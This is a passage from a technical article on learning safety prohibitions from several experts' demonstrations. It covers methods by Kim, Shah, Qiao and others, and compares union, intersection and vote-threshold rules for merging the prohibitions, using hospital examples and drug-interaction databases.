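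Discarding candidates in this way gives every expert something close to a veto over prohibitions. If one expert regularly does something, any constraint that forbids only that thing is discarded. Doing it rarely may not be enough to rule the constraint out, because only the total rating matters and negative ratings elsewhere can offset it. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks, the resulting policies are about as safe as the experts' and earn about as much reward, on average over similar new tasks.

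Kim and colleagues' maze experiment is the most direct evidence on whether to merge experts' rules before or after learning them. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals without walking through walls, with one expert policy demonstrating each goal. A network trained on a single goal marked false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The researchers trained ten such networks separately and combined their outputs, once by averaging and once by taking the maximum. Neither combination recovered the maze, but a single network trained on all ten sets of demonstrations recovered it approximately.

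The likely reason is that each separate network forbade corridors its own expert had no need to enter. Taking the maximum keeps every network's false prohibitions. Averaging gives nine networks with no data on a corridor nine times the weight of the one whose expert walked down it. In joint training, one expert's safe passage counts as evidence that the corridor is allowed for all of them. When experts follow the same rules, it is therefore better to pool their demonstrations before inferring the prohibitions.

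Pooling is dangerous when the experts differ in ability. Kim and colleagues assume that the environment responds to actions the same way in every task, which is not true of the two cars with different brakes. If the first car passes safely close to a wall, rules learned from both cars' demonstrations may allow the second car to pass at the same distance, where it would crash.

### Separating preferences from shared rules

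Shah and colleagues assume that the experts share hard prohibitions but want different things, and that nobody has recorded which expert made which demonstration. Their method, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, extends the likelihood test that Scobee and Sastry used for a single expert. If there are K groups of experts, the probability of a path that avoids the forbidden set C is

sum over groups k of share_k × exp(reward of the path for group k) / Z(C, k),

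and a path that enters C has probability zero. Here share_k is the proportion of demonstrations from group k, and Z(C, k) is Scobee and Sastry's Z(C) calculated with that group's reward.

The algorithm cycles through three updates. It first calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each group. It then adjusts each group's share and reward to fit the demonstrations that probably belong to that group. Finally, it runs Scobee and Sastry's greedy search over the cells that no expert visited, scoring each cell by the joint likelihood of all the demonstrations. The next cycle starts with the new prohibitions in place.

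Grouping experts by preference should help because a shortcut may tempt only some of them. If half love walking on grass and half prefer rocks, a forbidden patch of grass tempts only the first half, and their detours around it are strong evidence of a rule against it. A learner that fits one average preference to everybody would underestimate how much the grass tempts those experts.

On a five-by-five grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 between the true and inferred constraints. The error was 0.25 for the method from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural network. If each of the 25 cells is either right or wrong, an error of 0.027 means about two-thirds of a cell is wrong per run, and 0.25 means about six are.

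Little of this improvement seems to come from the grouping. Shah and colleagues ran their own method on 50 random datasets from two kinds of expert, once with two preference groups and once with one:

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred prohibitions that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of real prohibitions found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

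With one group, the method already matches the headline error of 0.027. Adding a second group reduces the error by about a tenth of a cell per run, far less than the variation between datasets. Most of the gain over the older methods must therefore come from some other difference, perhaps that this method learns the reward from the data. Two groups fit the demonstrations slightly better, and grouping might matter more where preferences diverge further, but this experiment gives little reason to expect grouping to produce better prohibitions.

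The remaining errors include the false prohibitions in dry cells that neither kind of expert had visited, and their number depends on the threshold. Of the four values that Shah and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 2, the highest produced the fewest false prohibitions, but they warn that too high a threshold misses real ones. With too low a threshold, the method again confuses preference with prohibition by forbidding a tile that the experts merely disliked.

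Two recent approaches could help with unvisited places. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, published in 2025, describes a learner that identifies where it is least certain about the constraint, then chooses start and goal positions for new demonstrations to reduce that uncertainty. With several experts, the same idea could direct each request to the expert whose demonstrations have the relevant gap. Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm scores each action by its expected reward together with an assessment of whether the resulting states are safe. Because it doesn't produce a list of prohibitions, it can treat an unfamiliar state as doubtful without forbidding it.

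### What one careless visit does

Shah and colleagues' method has the same drawback that Scobee and Sastry noted in theirs, but it matters more with several experts, because one visit by one careless expert marks a cell as permitted for everyone. The method takes the intersection of the experts' prohibitions.

The problem grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose each demonstration includes one chance to enter a forbidden cell, and experts enter it by mistake 2 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one demonstration enters the cell, and so removes the prohibition, is 33 per cent with 20 demonstrations and 87 per cent with 100. Under this rule, more data removes real prohibitions as well as false ones.

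Shah and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this weakness, because their simulator made it impossible to enter the water. One fix is to assign a small probability, instead of zero, to any path that breaks a prohibition, as in the calculation of whether C's use of action 2 was a slip. A single visit would then count against the prohibition without ruling it out. But the learner would need an estimate of the slip rate, and it could forbid a cell that experts visit rarely but legitimately.

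### A separate set of rules for each type

The opposite approach is to assume that experts have the same goal but different constraints. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cars and trucks, which should keep different distances from the vehicle in front. A dataset of vehicle movements may not label which vehicles are trucks, so the learner has to work out the types and their constraints together.

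It identifies the type from a whole trajectory, because different types behave alike much of the time. When the road ahead is empty, a truck and a car may do exactly the same thing. For each type z, the method estimates how often that type visits each state–action pair, which gives a density p(s, a | z). It then assigns a trajectory to the type with the highest value of

sum over steps of log p(s, a | z).

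Small differences add up quickly. If each step is 10 per cent more likely for a truck than for a car, and the two types are equally common, one step gives a 52 per cent probability that the vehicle is a truck. Fifty such steps, treated as independent, give 99 per cent. Qiao and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem that two different policies cannot produce the same long-run frequencies of state–action pairs. But the theorem covers exact frequencies, and a short recording provides only a rough estimate of them.

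For each type z, the method then learns a permissibility function φ(s, a | z), which estimates the probability that an action is safe for that type. The cost of a trajectory is 1 minus the product of φ over all its steps, so a single step with φ near 0 brings the cost of the whole trajectory close to 1. Training raises φ for steps in the recordings assigned to type z and lowers it for steps that the current imitation policy for z takes. If the imitation policy keeps taking a high-reward shortcut that experts of that type avoid, φ falls for that shortcut.

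The policy update trains an imitator for each type z to maximise reward while keeping the sum of log φ along its path above a limit. It also rewards behaviour typical of that type, because the types might otherwise converge on the same behaviour. Qiao and colleagues first based this extra reward on the log of the probability that a trajectory belongs to type z, but it penalised unusual trajectories so heavily that it could outweigh the task's reward. The final version instead compares each step with the most distinctive steps of each type. The algorithm then reassigns the expert recordings and repeats these steps until the imitators reproduce what the experts did.

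### Tests with opposed constraints

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types that moved in opposite directions. On the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, one type was forbidden to go below position −3 and the other to go above 3. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the trained policy broke each type's rule. The first type's figure is before the slash.

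| Robot | One constraint model for both types | Types identified from single steps | Types identified from whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100 / 50 | 25 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Ant | 0 / 67 | 34 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Swimmer | 79 / 100 | 73 / 100 | 55 / 28 |
| Walker | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 31 / 25 |

A single constraint had little chance of working here. Each type routinely goes where the other must not, so pooling the recordings makes both forbidden regions look permitted. The comparison clearly shows that rules can be too different to share, but it is less informative about experts who agree on most things and differ on a few, which is the more common situation in a hospital.

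The method used to identify the types also matters. Separate models that identified types from single steps still broke the rules often, and on the Walker they prevented all violations for one type and none for the other. With the final method, the Walker still broke its rules in 31 per cent of runs for one type and 25 per cent for the other, although the demonstrations contained no violations. The Walker's forbidden region began only 0.1 units from the origin, compared with 3 for the Half-Cheetah, which may have left less room for error. The results vary a lot across only three random seeds, so the exact rates for the Walker and Swimmer are uncertain.

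In another test, Qiao and colleagues deliberately assigned the wrong type to 20 per cent of the expert trajectories in the first round of training. The method recovered because it reassigns the trajectories in every round. This suggests it can tolerate some early errors, but the test doesn't show what happens when the types overlap so much that later assignments are wrong too.

The highway test is closer to a real conflict. Using vehicle recordings from German motorways, Qiao and colleagues defined one type of driver that keeps at least 20 metres from other cars and another that keeps at least 40. Across four scenarios, the imitator of the first type always stayed more than 20 metres away. The imitator of the second mostly stayed more than 40 metres away, but a hard prohibition allows no exceptions. They call the results preliminary. The method also ignores interactions between drivers, although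 the gap between two cars depends on both drivers.

Using separate rules requires knowing which set applies to each case. On a road this may be easy, because a camera can distinguish a truck from a car. Mistaking a truck for a car is the more serious error, because a truck that follows the 20-metre rule may not be able to stop, while a car that follows the 40-metre rule wastes some space. With clinicians, there may be no such sign. If A forbids action 3 on principle and B doesn't, nothing about the next patient determines whose rule is correct, so separate sets describe the disagreement accurately without resolving it.

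### The same records under each learner

The rules learned from the three clinicians' records depend heavily on the choice of learner. In the table, the last method is assumed to put clinician A in one type and B and C in another.

| Learner | Actions it could forbid | What it makes of A's avoidance of action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | 1 and 4 completely; 2 above 5% of occasions and 3 above 45% | One end of the permitted range |
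| Kim and colleagues | 1 and 4, and possibly 2 | Compatible with any reward that makes action 3 unattractive to A |
| Shah and colleagues | 1 and 4 | A preference |
| Qiao and colleagues | For A: 1, 2, 3 and 4. For B and C: 1 and 4, and possibly 2 | A prohibition for A's type |

A method that could forbid an action won't necessarily do so. The last three methods also require evidence that the action was tempting, and that assessment depends on the known or inferred reward.

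Shah and colleagues' method cannot discover that A has a private prohibition on action 3, because B and C took that action. Qiao and colleagues' method has the opposite problem, because it gives every type the same reward and so has to explain any difference in behaviour as a difference in constraints. If A just prefers another treatment, the method will record a prohibition that doesn't exist. Before choosing between the two methods, it helps to look for cases where A's favourite treatment was unavailable or clearly worse.

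A hospital probably has many prohibitions that everybody shares and a few that differ between experts. None of these four methods is built to learn both kinds at once. Qiao and colleagues' method could learn a shared prohibition separately for each type of expert, but it would learn each copy from only part of the evidence. A better design might pool the evidence for each prohibition by default and split it only where the records show clear differences between types.

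### Choosing the number of types

Both Shah's and Qiao's methods require the user to fix the number of types in advance. When the types have different constraints, this number implicitly determines how the constraints are merged. With a single type, the learner pools all the experts and drops any prohibition that one group ignores. It learns a separate list for each expert if there are as many types as experts, but then each entry has less evidence behind it.

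Splitting the records can make a cautious learner much more likely to forbid a permitted action. If clinicians use the action on 5 per cent of occasions, a learner that pools all three clinicians' records has a 4.6 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding it, as calculated earlier. With three separate lists, the chance that at least one wrongly forbids it is 74 per cent. Liu and colleagues classify the methods of Lindner, Kim and Qiao as suited to demonstrations that cover the environment fully, and each additional type makes that condition harder to meet.

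*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tries to infer the number of groups from the data using a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that does not fix this number in advance. The algorithm reassigns each trajectory in turn, either to an existing group or to a new one. The probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by how well its reward explains the trajectory. The probability of starting a new group is proportional to a constant, α, multiplied by how well a randomly drawn reward explains the trajectory. A larger α produces more groups.

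With 20 trajectories from two types on a ten-by-ten grid, the method found both types and assigned every trajectory correctly after 500 passes through the data. A test run with the same α but only 300 passes found three groups, and its assignments scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three true types, Katupilla and Lakshminath report that the method found the right number of groups but scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on assignments. On one grid, it repeatedly merged two of the types because their paths overlapped too much. On another, the type meant to seek blue objects had none to seek, so it differed from the others only in avoiding red ones.

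They conclude that the limit was how differently the types behaved in that environment, and changing α did not help. This is a bad sign for grouping experts by their prohibitions, because two experts who differ over one prohibition behave differently only when the forbidden action is tempting. The rest of their records may be indistinguishable. A method could count the types correctly and still assign many of A's cases to B's rules.

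In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) group the trajectories before inferring rewards. They train a neural network to represent each trajectory as a point, with similar behaviour close together. They then link each point to its nearest neighbours, find closely connected clusters, and infer a separate reward for each cluster. In tests with 3, 6 and 12 types, this gave better groups and rewards than an earlier method that had to assume the number of types. It also makes errors easier to trace, because a user can inspect the groups before inferring any rewards.

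Experts can behave differently while following the same rules, though. This method might well separate drivers who turn left from drivers who turn right because their paths are so different, even though they obey the same traffic laws. Inferring prohibitions separately for each cluster would then lose the variety of tasks that made joint learning work in Kim and colleagues' maze. Both this method and the Dirichlet process were designed for rewards, and applying them to prohibitions would require a measure of similarity based on what experts avoid even when it would earn them more reward.

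An expert's type may also change within a single recording. A clinician might follow one rule for most of a patient's stay and another once the patient is dying. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, a 2026 paper, assigns a reward function to each step instead of to the whole trajectory. Liu and colleagues describe an older method that divides a trajectory into segments and infers a goal and a set of constraints for each. These methods could represent a conditional rule more faithfully, but each segment provides less evidence about who or what produced it than a whole trajectory would.

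A hospital can often avoid the grouping problem because its records name the clinician who made each decision. It can infer a list of prohibitions for each clinician and then combine the lists by a rule that people can inspect and change. This works only if each list leaves an action blank when the clinician had no real opportunity to take it. In the maze experiment, the separate networks filled such gaps with false walls, and neither averaging nor taking the maximum could remove the false walls without also removing the real ones.

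## Merging the sets: union, intersection and vote thresholds

Once a hospital has a separate list of prohibitions for each of n clinicians, the simplest way to merge them is to count how many lists forbid each action. The merged rules forbid an action if at least k lists do, where k is the vote threshold. Setting k to 1 gives the union, which forbids any action on at least one list. Setting k to n gives the intersection, which forbids only the actions on every list. The smallest k above n/2 gives a majority vote.

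Union and intersection swap when people describe the same rules by what they allow. The union of the prohibitions allows only the intersection of the permitted sets, since no expert may forbid the action, while the intersection of the prohibitions allows anything that at least one expert permits. With n experts, forbidding an action when at least k vote to forbid it is the same as allowing it when at least n − k + 1 vote to allow it. Researchers who study voting usually count approvals, so their "unanimity" rule, under which everyone must approve, corresponds to the union of prohibitions.

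A learner can also be cautious about behaviour no expert showed while being permissive where experts disagree. Liu and colleagues call the shared constraint in Lindner and colleagues' method "worst-case", but it permits whatever any one expert did, so it merges rules as the intersection does.

### The five actions again

With A's entry for action 4 left blank, the count for that action covers only B and C.

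| | A | B | C | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Action 2 | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Action 3 | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| Action 4 | No verdict | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Action 5 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

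If the hospital counted A's blank as permission, the intersection would lose action 4, although B and C avoided it on all 40 of their occasions. If it treated C's one use of action 2 as a slip, C's list would forbid action 2, and the intersection would grow to 1, 2 and 4, matching the majority's list. If A also turned out merely to prefer another treatment to action 3, the union would shrink to the same list, and the choice of merging rule would make no difference. Usually some disagreement remains after these checks, and then it matters what mistakes each rule tends to make.

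### Error rates with five experts

Take five experts whose lists each forbid a dangerous action with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.2. These are invented figures, and the second allows for habits and preferences that the learner mistook for prohibitions. If the experts err independently, the probability that exactly s of the n lists forbid an action is

(n choose s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s),

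where p is 0.9 for a dangerous action and 0.2 for a harmless one. The union misses a danger only when all five lists omit it, which has a probability of 0.1 to the power 5. It forbids a harmless action unless all five lists allow it, and the probability of that is 0.8 to the power 5, or 33 per cent.

| Lists that must forbid the action | Missed dangers | False prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 0.001% | 67% |
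| 2 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 (intersection) | 41% | 0.03% |

One expert's list alone would miss 10 per cent of dangers and forbid 20 per cent of harmless actions. Only thresholds of three and four votes improve on both rates. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. As a group grows, both error rates approach zero only if the required fraction of votes lies between the rates at which members flag harmless and dangerous actions, here 20 and 90 per cent. The union requires one vote in five, exactly the lower limit, and the intersection requires all five, above the upper limit.

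Nothing in this argument favours a majority over other thresholds. Suppose 25 experts' lists each forbid a certain kind of danger only 40 per cent of the time, and harmless actions 5 per cent of the time. Learners that forbid no more than they must could well produce such lists. A majority vote would miss 85 per cent of these dangers, compared with 60 per cent for a single expert's list. A threshold of five votes would miss only 0.9 per cent of them and would falsely forbid 0.7 per cent of harmless actions.

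### Choosing the threshold from the costs

To choose a threshold, the hospital has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false prohibition. Call that ratio R, and let π be the share of actions that are dangerous. When exactly s lists forbid an action, a ban does less expected harm than permission if

R > [(1 − π)/π] × [P(s lists forbid it, given harmless) / P(s lists forbid it, given dangerous)].

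The first bracket gives the odds that an action is harmless before counting the votes, and the second adjusts those odds for the votes. If 10 per cent of actions are dangerous, the starting odds are 9 to 1. The probability that exactly one of the five lists forbids an action is 0.41 if the action is harmless and 0.00045 if it is dangerous, a ratio of about 910. Banning an action that only one expert avoids is therefore justified only if a missed danger is more than about 8,200 times as bad as a false prohibition.

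Each further list that forbids the action divides this figure by 36. Two lists justify a ban if a missed danger is at least about 228 times as bad as a needless ban, and three if it is at least about 6.3 times as bad. A majority is therefore the right rule for any R between 6.3 and 228, so the hospital doesn't need an exact value. If only 1 per cent of actions are dangerous, these thresholds are eleven times as high.

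The union suits cases where a mistake could kill someone and a needless ban does almost no harm. It makes much less sense when the ban withholds a treatment that some patients need, because a needless ban may then be deadly too.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves more generally that the cut-off gives the best threshold whenever each additional approval makes an option more likely to be good. It also proves that the best threshold never becomes more lenient as the penalty for missing a danger increases.

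### When the experts share habits

The calculation is fragile because it treats the experts as independent. Clinicians train together and read the same guidelines, so they may all overlook the same danger. Suppose all five experts follow a former teacher, who was no more accurate than they are, on one action in ten and judge the other nine independently. The union then misses 1 per cent of dangers, a thousand times as many as before, and false prohibitions under the intersection rise from 0.03 to 2 per cent.

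The evidence in the votes changes as well:

| Lists that forbid the action | Cost ratio that justifies a ban, independent experts | The same, with a shared teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295,000 | 337 |
| 1 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| 2 | 228 | 228 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.29 |

With the shared teacher, an action that all five experts permit is more suspect than one that four permit and one avoids. The one avoidance proves that the group was not copying the teacher, so the other four permissions are independent evidence. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false prohibition, the rule with the lowest expected harm forbids an action that nobody avoids, allows one that a single expert avoids, and forbids one that two avoid, which no vote threshold can do. A hospital would not adopt this rule, but the example shows how weak the evidence from a unanimous record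 may be. Li and Hai find a similar reversal when voters' errors are more closely correlated on bad options than on good ones.

In their data, 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Li and Hai used half of the items to choose thresholds for committees of models and the other half to measure the losses. On their scale, a plain majority lost 60.25 points, a threshold that accounted for costs but assumed independence lost 52.50, and one that also modelled the correlations lost 50.77. The two cost-based methods chose different thresholds in 40.9 per cent of cases, but most of the improvement came from considering costs at all. We can infer little about clinicians from the size of the correlations among language models, but it seems likely that a hospital would also gain something from a rough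 cost calculation, even if it wrongly assumed independence.

There is direct evidence that doctors share errors. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, along with each patient's true cancer status. Each radiologist had decided whether to recall the patient for more tests without consulting the others. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2 per cent of the patients with cancer and 33.6 per cent of those without. If five such radiologists erred independently, a majority of them would recall about 91 per cent of the patients with cancer and about 21 per cent of those without.

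Real groups of five fell far short of achieving both. They caught 86.1 per cent of cancers when the threshold was set to keep false alarms near the individual rate, and recalled 22.6 per cent of healthy patients when it was set to keep detection near the individual rate. Groups still beat their own best member on average, and the gains levelled off at around nine readers. Nobody had to infer these radiologists' rules from their behaviour, so lists learned from demonstrations would contain additional errors. The lists would also share some of those errors if one algorithm with one mistaken reward function produced them all.

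Adding experts does not remove an error they all share. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove that when some situations mislead everybody, larger groups can keep improving, but their accuracy usually stops short of certainty. A hospital may therefore learn more from five clinicians who trained in different places than from twenty in one department.

### When the merged rules leave nothing to do

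Whatever its error rate on single actions, the union can forbid every available option when a person or machine has to act. If one expert's rules forbid the lower of two bridges and another's forbid the upper, the union leaves no way across. With the five independent experts above and four harmless options, the union has about a 20 per cent chance of forbidding all four, compared with about one in 90,000 for a majority vote.

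That small figure assumes that the verdicts on different options are unrelated, but in practice they are often linked. Suppose a patient can have drug X, drug Y or no drug, and three clinicians, D, E and F, disagree:

| | Drug X | Drug Y | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician D | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Clinician E | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Clinician F | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
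| Majority | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Each clinician's list is workable because it leaves exactly one option. But two of the three clinicians forbid each option, so a majority vote on each rule separately forbids everything.

Theorists call this judgement aggregation: combining several people's consistent sets of yes-or-no verdicts into one consistent set. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, a 2014 paper, gives the exact condition, called the median property, under which majority voting always produces a consistent set. It requires that every inconsistent set of verdicts contain two that contradict each other. If the only options were drug X and drug Y, a majority of an odd number of clinicians could never forbid both. With three options, any two prohibitions are compatible but all three together are not, so the condition fails.

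Dietrich and List prove that the difficulty goes well beyond majorities. When three or more verdicts are linked in this way, no merging rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- It accepts any combination of consistent lists.
- It always returns a consistent list.
- It treats all experts alike.
- It favours neither list when the group is divided between two. If a subgroup's list wins, that subgroup would also win if the two sides swapped lists.
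- It decides each item only from the verdicts on that item.
- It keeps the same result if one more expert adopts that result as their own list.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* also describes an older theorem about issues with richer connections. If a rule accepts all consistent inputs, returns complete and consistent outputs, decides item by item, and respects every unanimous verdict, it must be a dictatorship, meaning it always copies one fixed person's list.

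For prohibitions, the fourth of Dietrich and List's conditions is easy to give up, because a missed danger and a false prohibition have different costs and there is no reason to treat them symmetrically. A high vote threshold does give it up, and it can guarantee that something stays permitted. Suppose a situation offers m options and every expert allows at least one. Then n experts cast at most n × (m − 1) prohibitions among them. Forbidding all m options takes at least k × m, so the merged rules always leave an option if

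k > n × (m − 1)/m.

To guarantee that the system can always act, five experts need a threshold of three if there are two options, four if there are three or four options, and five if there are more. This guarantee also lets the system do more dangerous things, because it moves the hospital towards the intersection, which missed 41 per cent of dangers in the earlier example.

### Merging whole lists

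Most other replies give up voting on each rule separately. One is to vote on the reasons for a rule and derive the rule from the result. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) explains this with a court of three judges, who must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but thinks the conduct would have breached one, and the third finds both. Two of the three judges accept each condition, so the plaintiff wins if the court votes on the conditions, but loses if it votes on the verdict, because two judges rule for the defendant.

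Clinicians could face the same choice over a drug that they should withhold only if it harms the kidneys and the patient's kidneys are weak. Voting on the two conditions always gives a consistent answer and lets the hospital check each condition against evidence. But a demonstration records only whether the clinician gave the drug, so using this method would require asking the clinicians for their reasons first.

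Distance-based merging needs only the lists. It picks the consistent list closest to the experts' lists, usually measured by Hamming distance, the number of verdicts on which two lists differ. For D, E and F, their own three lists tie for closest, each differing from the other two on two verdicts apiece. Suppose instead there are seven clinicians: three share D's list, two share E's and two share F's. Five of the seven forbid each drug, and four forbid leaving the patient untreated. The closest consistent list forbids both drugs and allows leaving the patient untreated, with a total of 8 differences from the seven clinicians' lists. Permitting only one of the drugs instead gives a total of 10.

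In effect, the method drops the prohibition with the narrowest majority. This is reasonable if all mistakes are equally bad, but here it leaves the patient untreated, which could be the worst outcome. To avoid this, the hospital can give some verdicts more weight. If a mistake about leaving the patient untreated counted more than three times as much as a mistake about a drug, the closest list would permit one of the drugs, though the votes would not determine which.

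The result also depends on how the distances are combined. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) considers both the sum and a rule called GMax, which first compares candidate lists by their greatest distance from any single source. If nine clinicians forbid the same four actions and a tenth forbids none of them, the sum keeps all four prohibitions. GMax keeps only two, so that no clinician differs from the result on more than two actions. Dropping the other two prohibitions is dangerous because the tenth clinician might be wrong, even though the compromise may seem fair to that clinician.

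A hospital could also rank the rules. Under a sequential priority rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes it, the group decides items in a fixed order, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. If D, E and F first consider leaving the patient untreated, then drug X, they forbid both and have to allow drug Y. If they start with the two drugs, the same votes forbid both drugs, and they have to allow leaving the patient untreated. The obvious way to order safety rules is by how much harm getting each one wrong would cause, so someone has to estimate those harms before the vote.

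The 2025 paper *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* applies a similar idea to conflicts between prohibitions and obligations. It aims to decide which rules to keep, change or drop so that the agent still follows the most important ones. A ranking of rules by importance should include the duty to treat the patient. Demonstrations are a poor source for this ranking because experts who can obey all their rules at once never show which one they would break first.

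Methods that merge whole lists are also open to manipulation. Dietrich and List prove that if the result on one item depends on verdicts about other items, someone can sometimes shift that result in their favour by misreporting a verdict. This hardly matters for old recordings, since the clinicians had no reason to manipulate a merger that did not exist yet. It could matter once staff know that their recorded behaviour will set the rules for everyone.

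### Limiting the veto

Under the union, every expert has a veto, so the most cautious one largely controls the result. Suppose one of the five experts' lists forbids 60 per cent of harmless actions and the other four each forbid 10 per cent, so that the average is still 20 per cent. The union forbids 74 per cent of harmless actions, and removing the cautious expert would cut this to 34 per cent. A majority vote among all five forbids only 3.3 per cent.

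Nobody needs to be unreasonable for this to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but any one of whom can launch a project alone. If each wrongly judges a harmful project to be good with probability p, the chance that at least one of N members launches it is

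1 − (1 − p)^N.

They point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block a good project. Both versions apply to merged prohibitions, since one expert's error can ban a harmless action under the union or permit a dangerous one under the intersection. With twenty independent experts at the original error rates, the union would forbid 99 per cent of harmless actions and the intersection would miss 88 per cent of dangerous actions.

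Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who know they hold this kind of power should demand stronger evidence before using it alone. In one of their examples, a project's true value and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. Each member of a group of four should then act alone only if their estimate is above 1, rather than 0. By symmetry, a member who can block a project should do so only if their estimate is below −1.

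Recorded experts cannot make this adjustment, because they did not know their habits would bind anyone else, so whoever merges the lists has to make it for them. For instance, the hospital could keep a prohibition that appears on just one expert's list only if that expert had refused the action many times when it was clearly the tempting choice.

Another approach limits how many options each group can veto. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group of s people out of n can have the power to exclude a fraction s/n of the options, whatever everyone else wants, but any greater power risks excluding everything. Under the paper's version, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and agree that more than a fraction 1 − s/n of all the options are better. With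 five experts and twenty actions, one expert can block up to three actions, the ones they rank lowest. Two experts with the same ranking can block up to seven, and three up to eleven.

This always leaves something permitted, but it may leave options that hardly anyone supports. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 52 of 319 cases, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer that less than half of the group approved of. Simple majority approval accepted an answer in 50 cases that a minority could have blocked with its share of the vetoes.

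They therefore propose an approval-weighted veto core, which measures a group's power against the number of people who approve of the option rather than against everybody. One expert opposed by four can block four of the twenty actions, two opposed by three can block thirteen, and three or more can block any action they disapprove of. Neither fault occurred with this rule on any dataset. But because it requires at least half of the experts to approve, it can forbid every option, as it would for D, E and F's patient, who has three.

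Applying either rule to demonstrations would be difficult, because both need each expert's ranking of the options. An expert's record may show that they avoided two actions, but not which they consider worse. The datasets also mostly concern values, where it is fair to give each person an equal share of the vetoes. Equal shares don't suit facts about danger. If one of the five experts knows of four deadly actions that the others have never encountered, but has only three vetoes, one of those actions stays permitted. That expert needs a way to show the others the evidence before the vote, so that they can change their own lists.

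## What merging does to real clinical rules

Hospitals already face conflicting prohibitions when they decide which drug combinations their prescribing software should warn about. Several publishers compile lists of drug interactions, which are combinations that make a drug more toxic or less effective, and the lists often disagree. These lists show what the union and the intersection of real safety rules contain, and how clinicians respond to them. Pharmacists and doctors write the lists from published studies, product labels and case reports rather than inferring them from what clinicians do. The lists therefore lack the slips and habits that complicate demonstrations, and they can't indicate how accurate learned rules would be.

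### Three databases and six blood thinners

Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, compared three databases that Swiss hospitals and pharmacies use. They looked up six drugs that prevent blood clots, for which an interaction can cause serious bleeding or a clot. Lexi-Interact listed 1,912 interactions, Pharmavista 1,031 and MediQ 783. The union contained 2,496, of which 330 (13.2 per cent) were in all three databases, 571 in two and 1,594 (63.8 per cent) in only one. (The published parts add up to one fewer than the total.)

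Most of these entries recommend monitoring, a different dose or no action at all, so they are not prohibitions. The nearest equivalent is a high-risk rating, which covers labels such as "avoid combination" and "contraindicated". Adding up the published counts for the six drugs gives the result of each vote threshold:

| Databases that must agree | Interactions listed | Interactions rated high-risk |
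|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 2,496 | 275 |
| 2 (majority) | 901 | 79 |
| 3 (intersection) | 330 | 12 |

The union of the databases' high-risk ratings contains 275 interactions, about 23 times as many as the intersection, and a single database strongly affects the size of each. Pharmavista was the only source for 109 of the ratings in the union. Lexi-Interact and Pharmavista agreed on 60 high-risk interactions, but MediQ gave only 12 of those its top rating, so the intersection contains only those 12.

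The pattern is similar for other drugs. Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, checked the medication of 627 patients against three databases. MediQ found the most interactions but rated only 10 of them severe, compared with 264 for Stockley's, a British reference work. At most 10 interactions could therefore be rated severe by all three databases, even if the other two agreed on many more.

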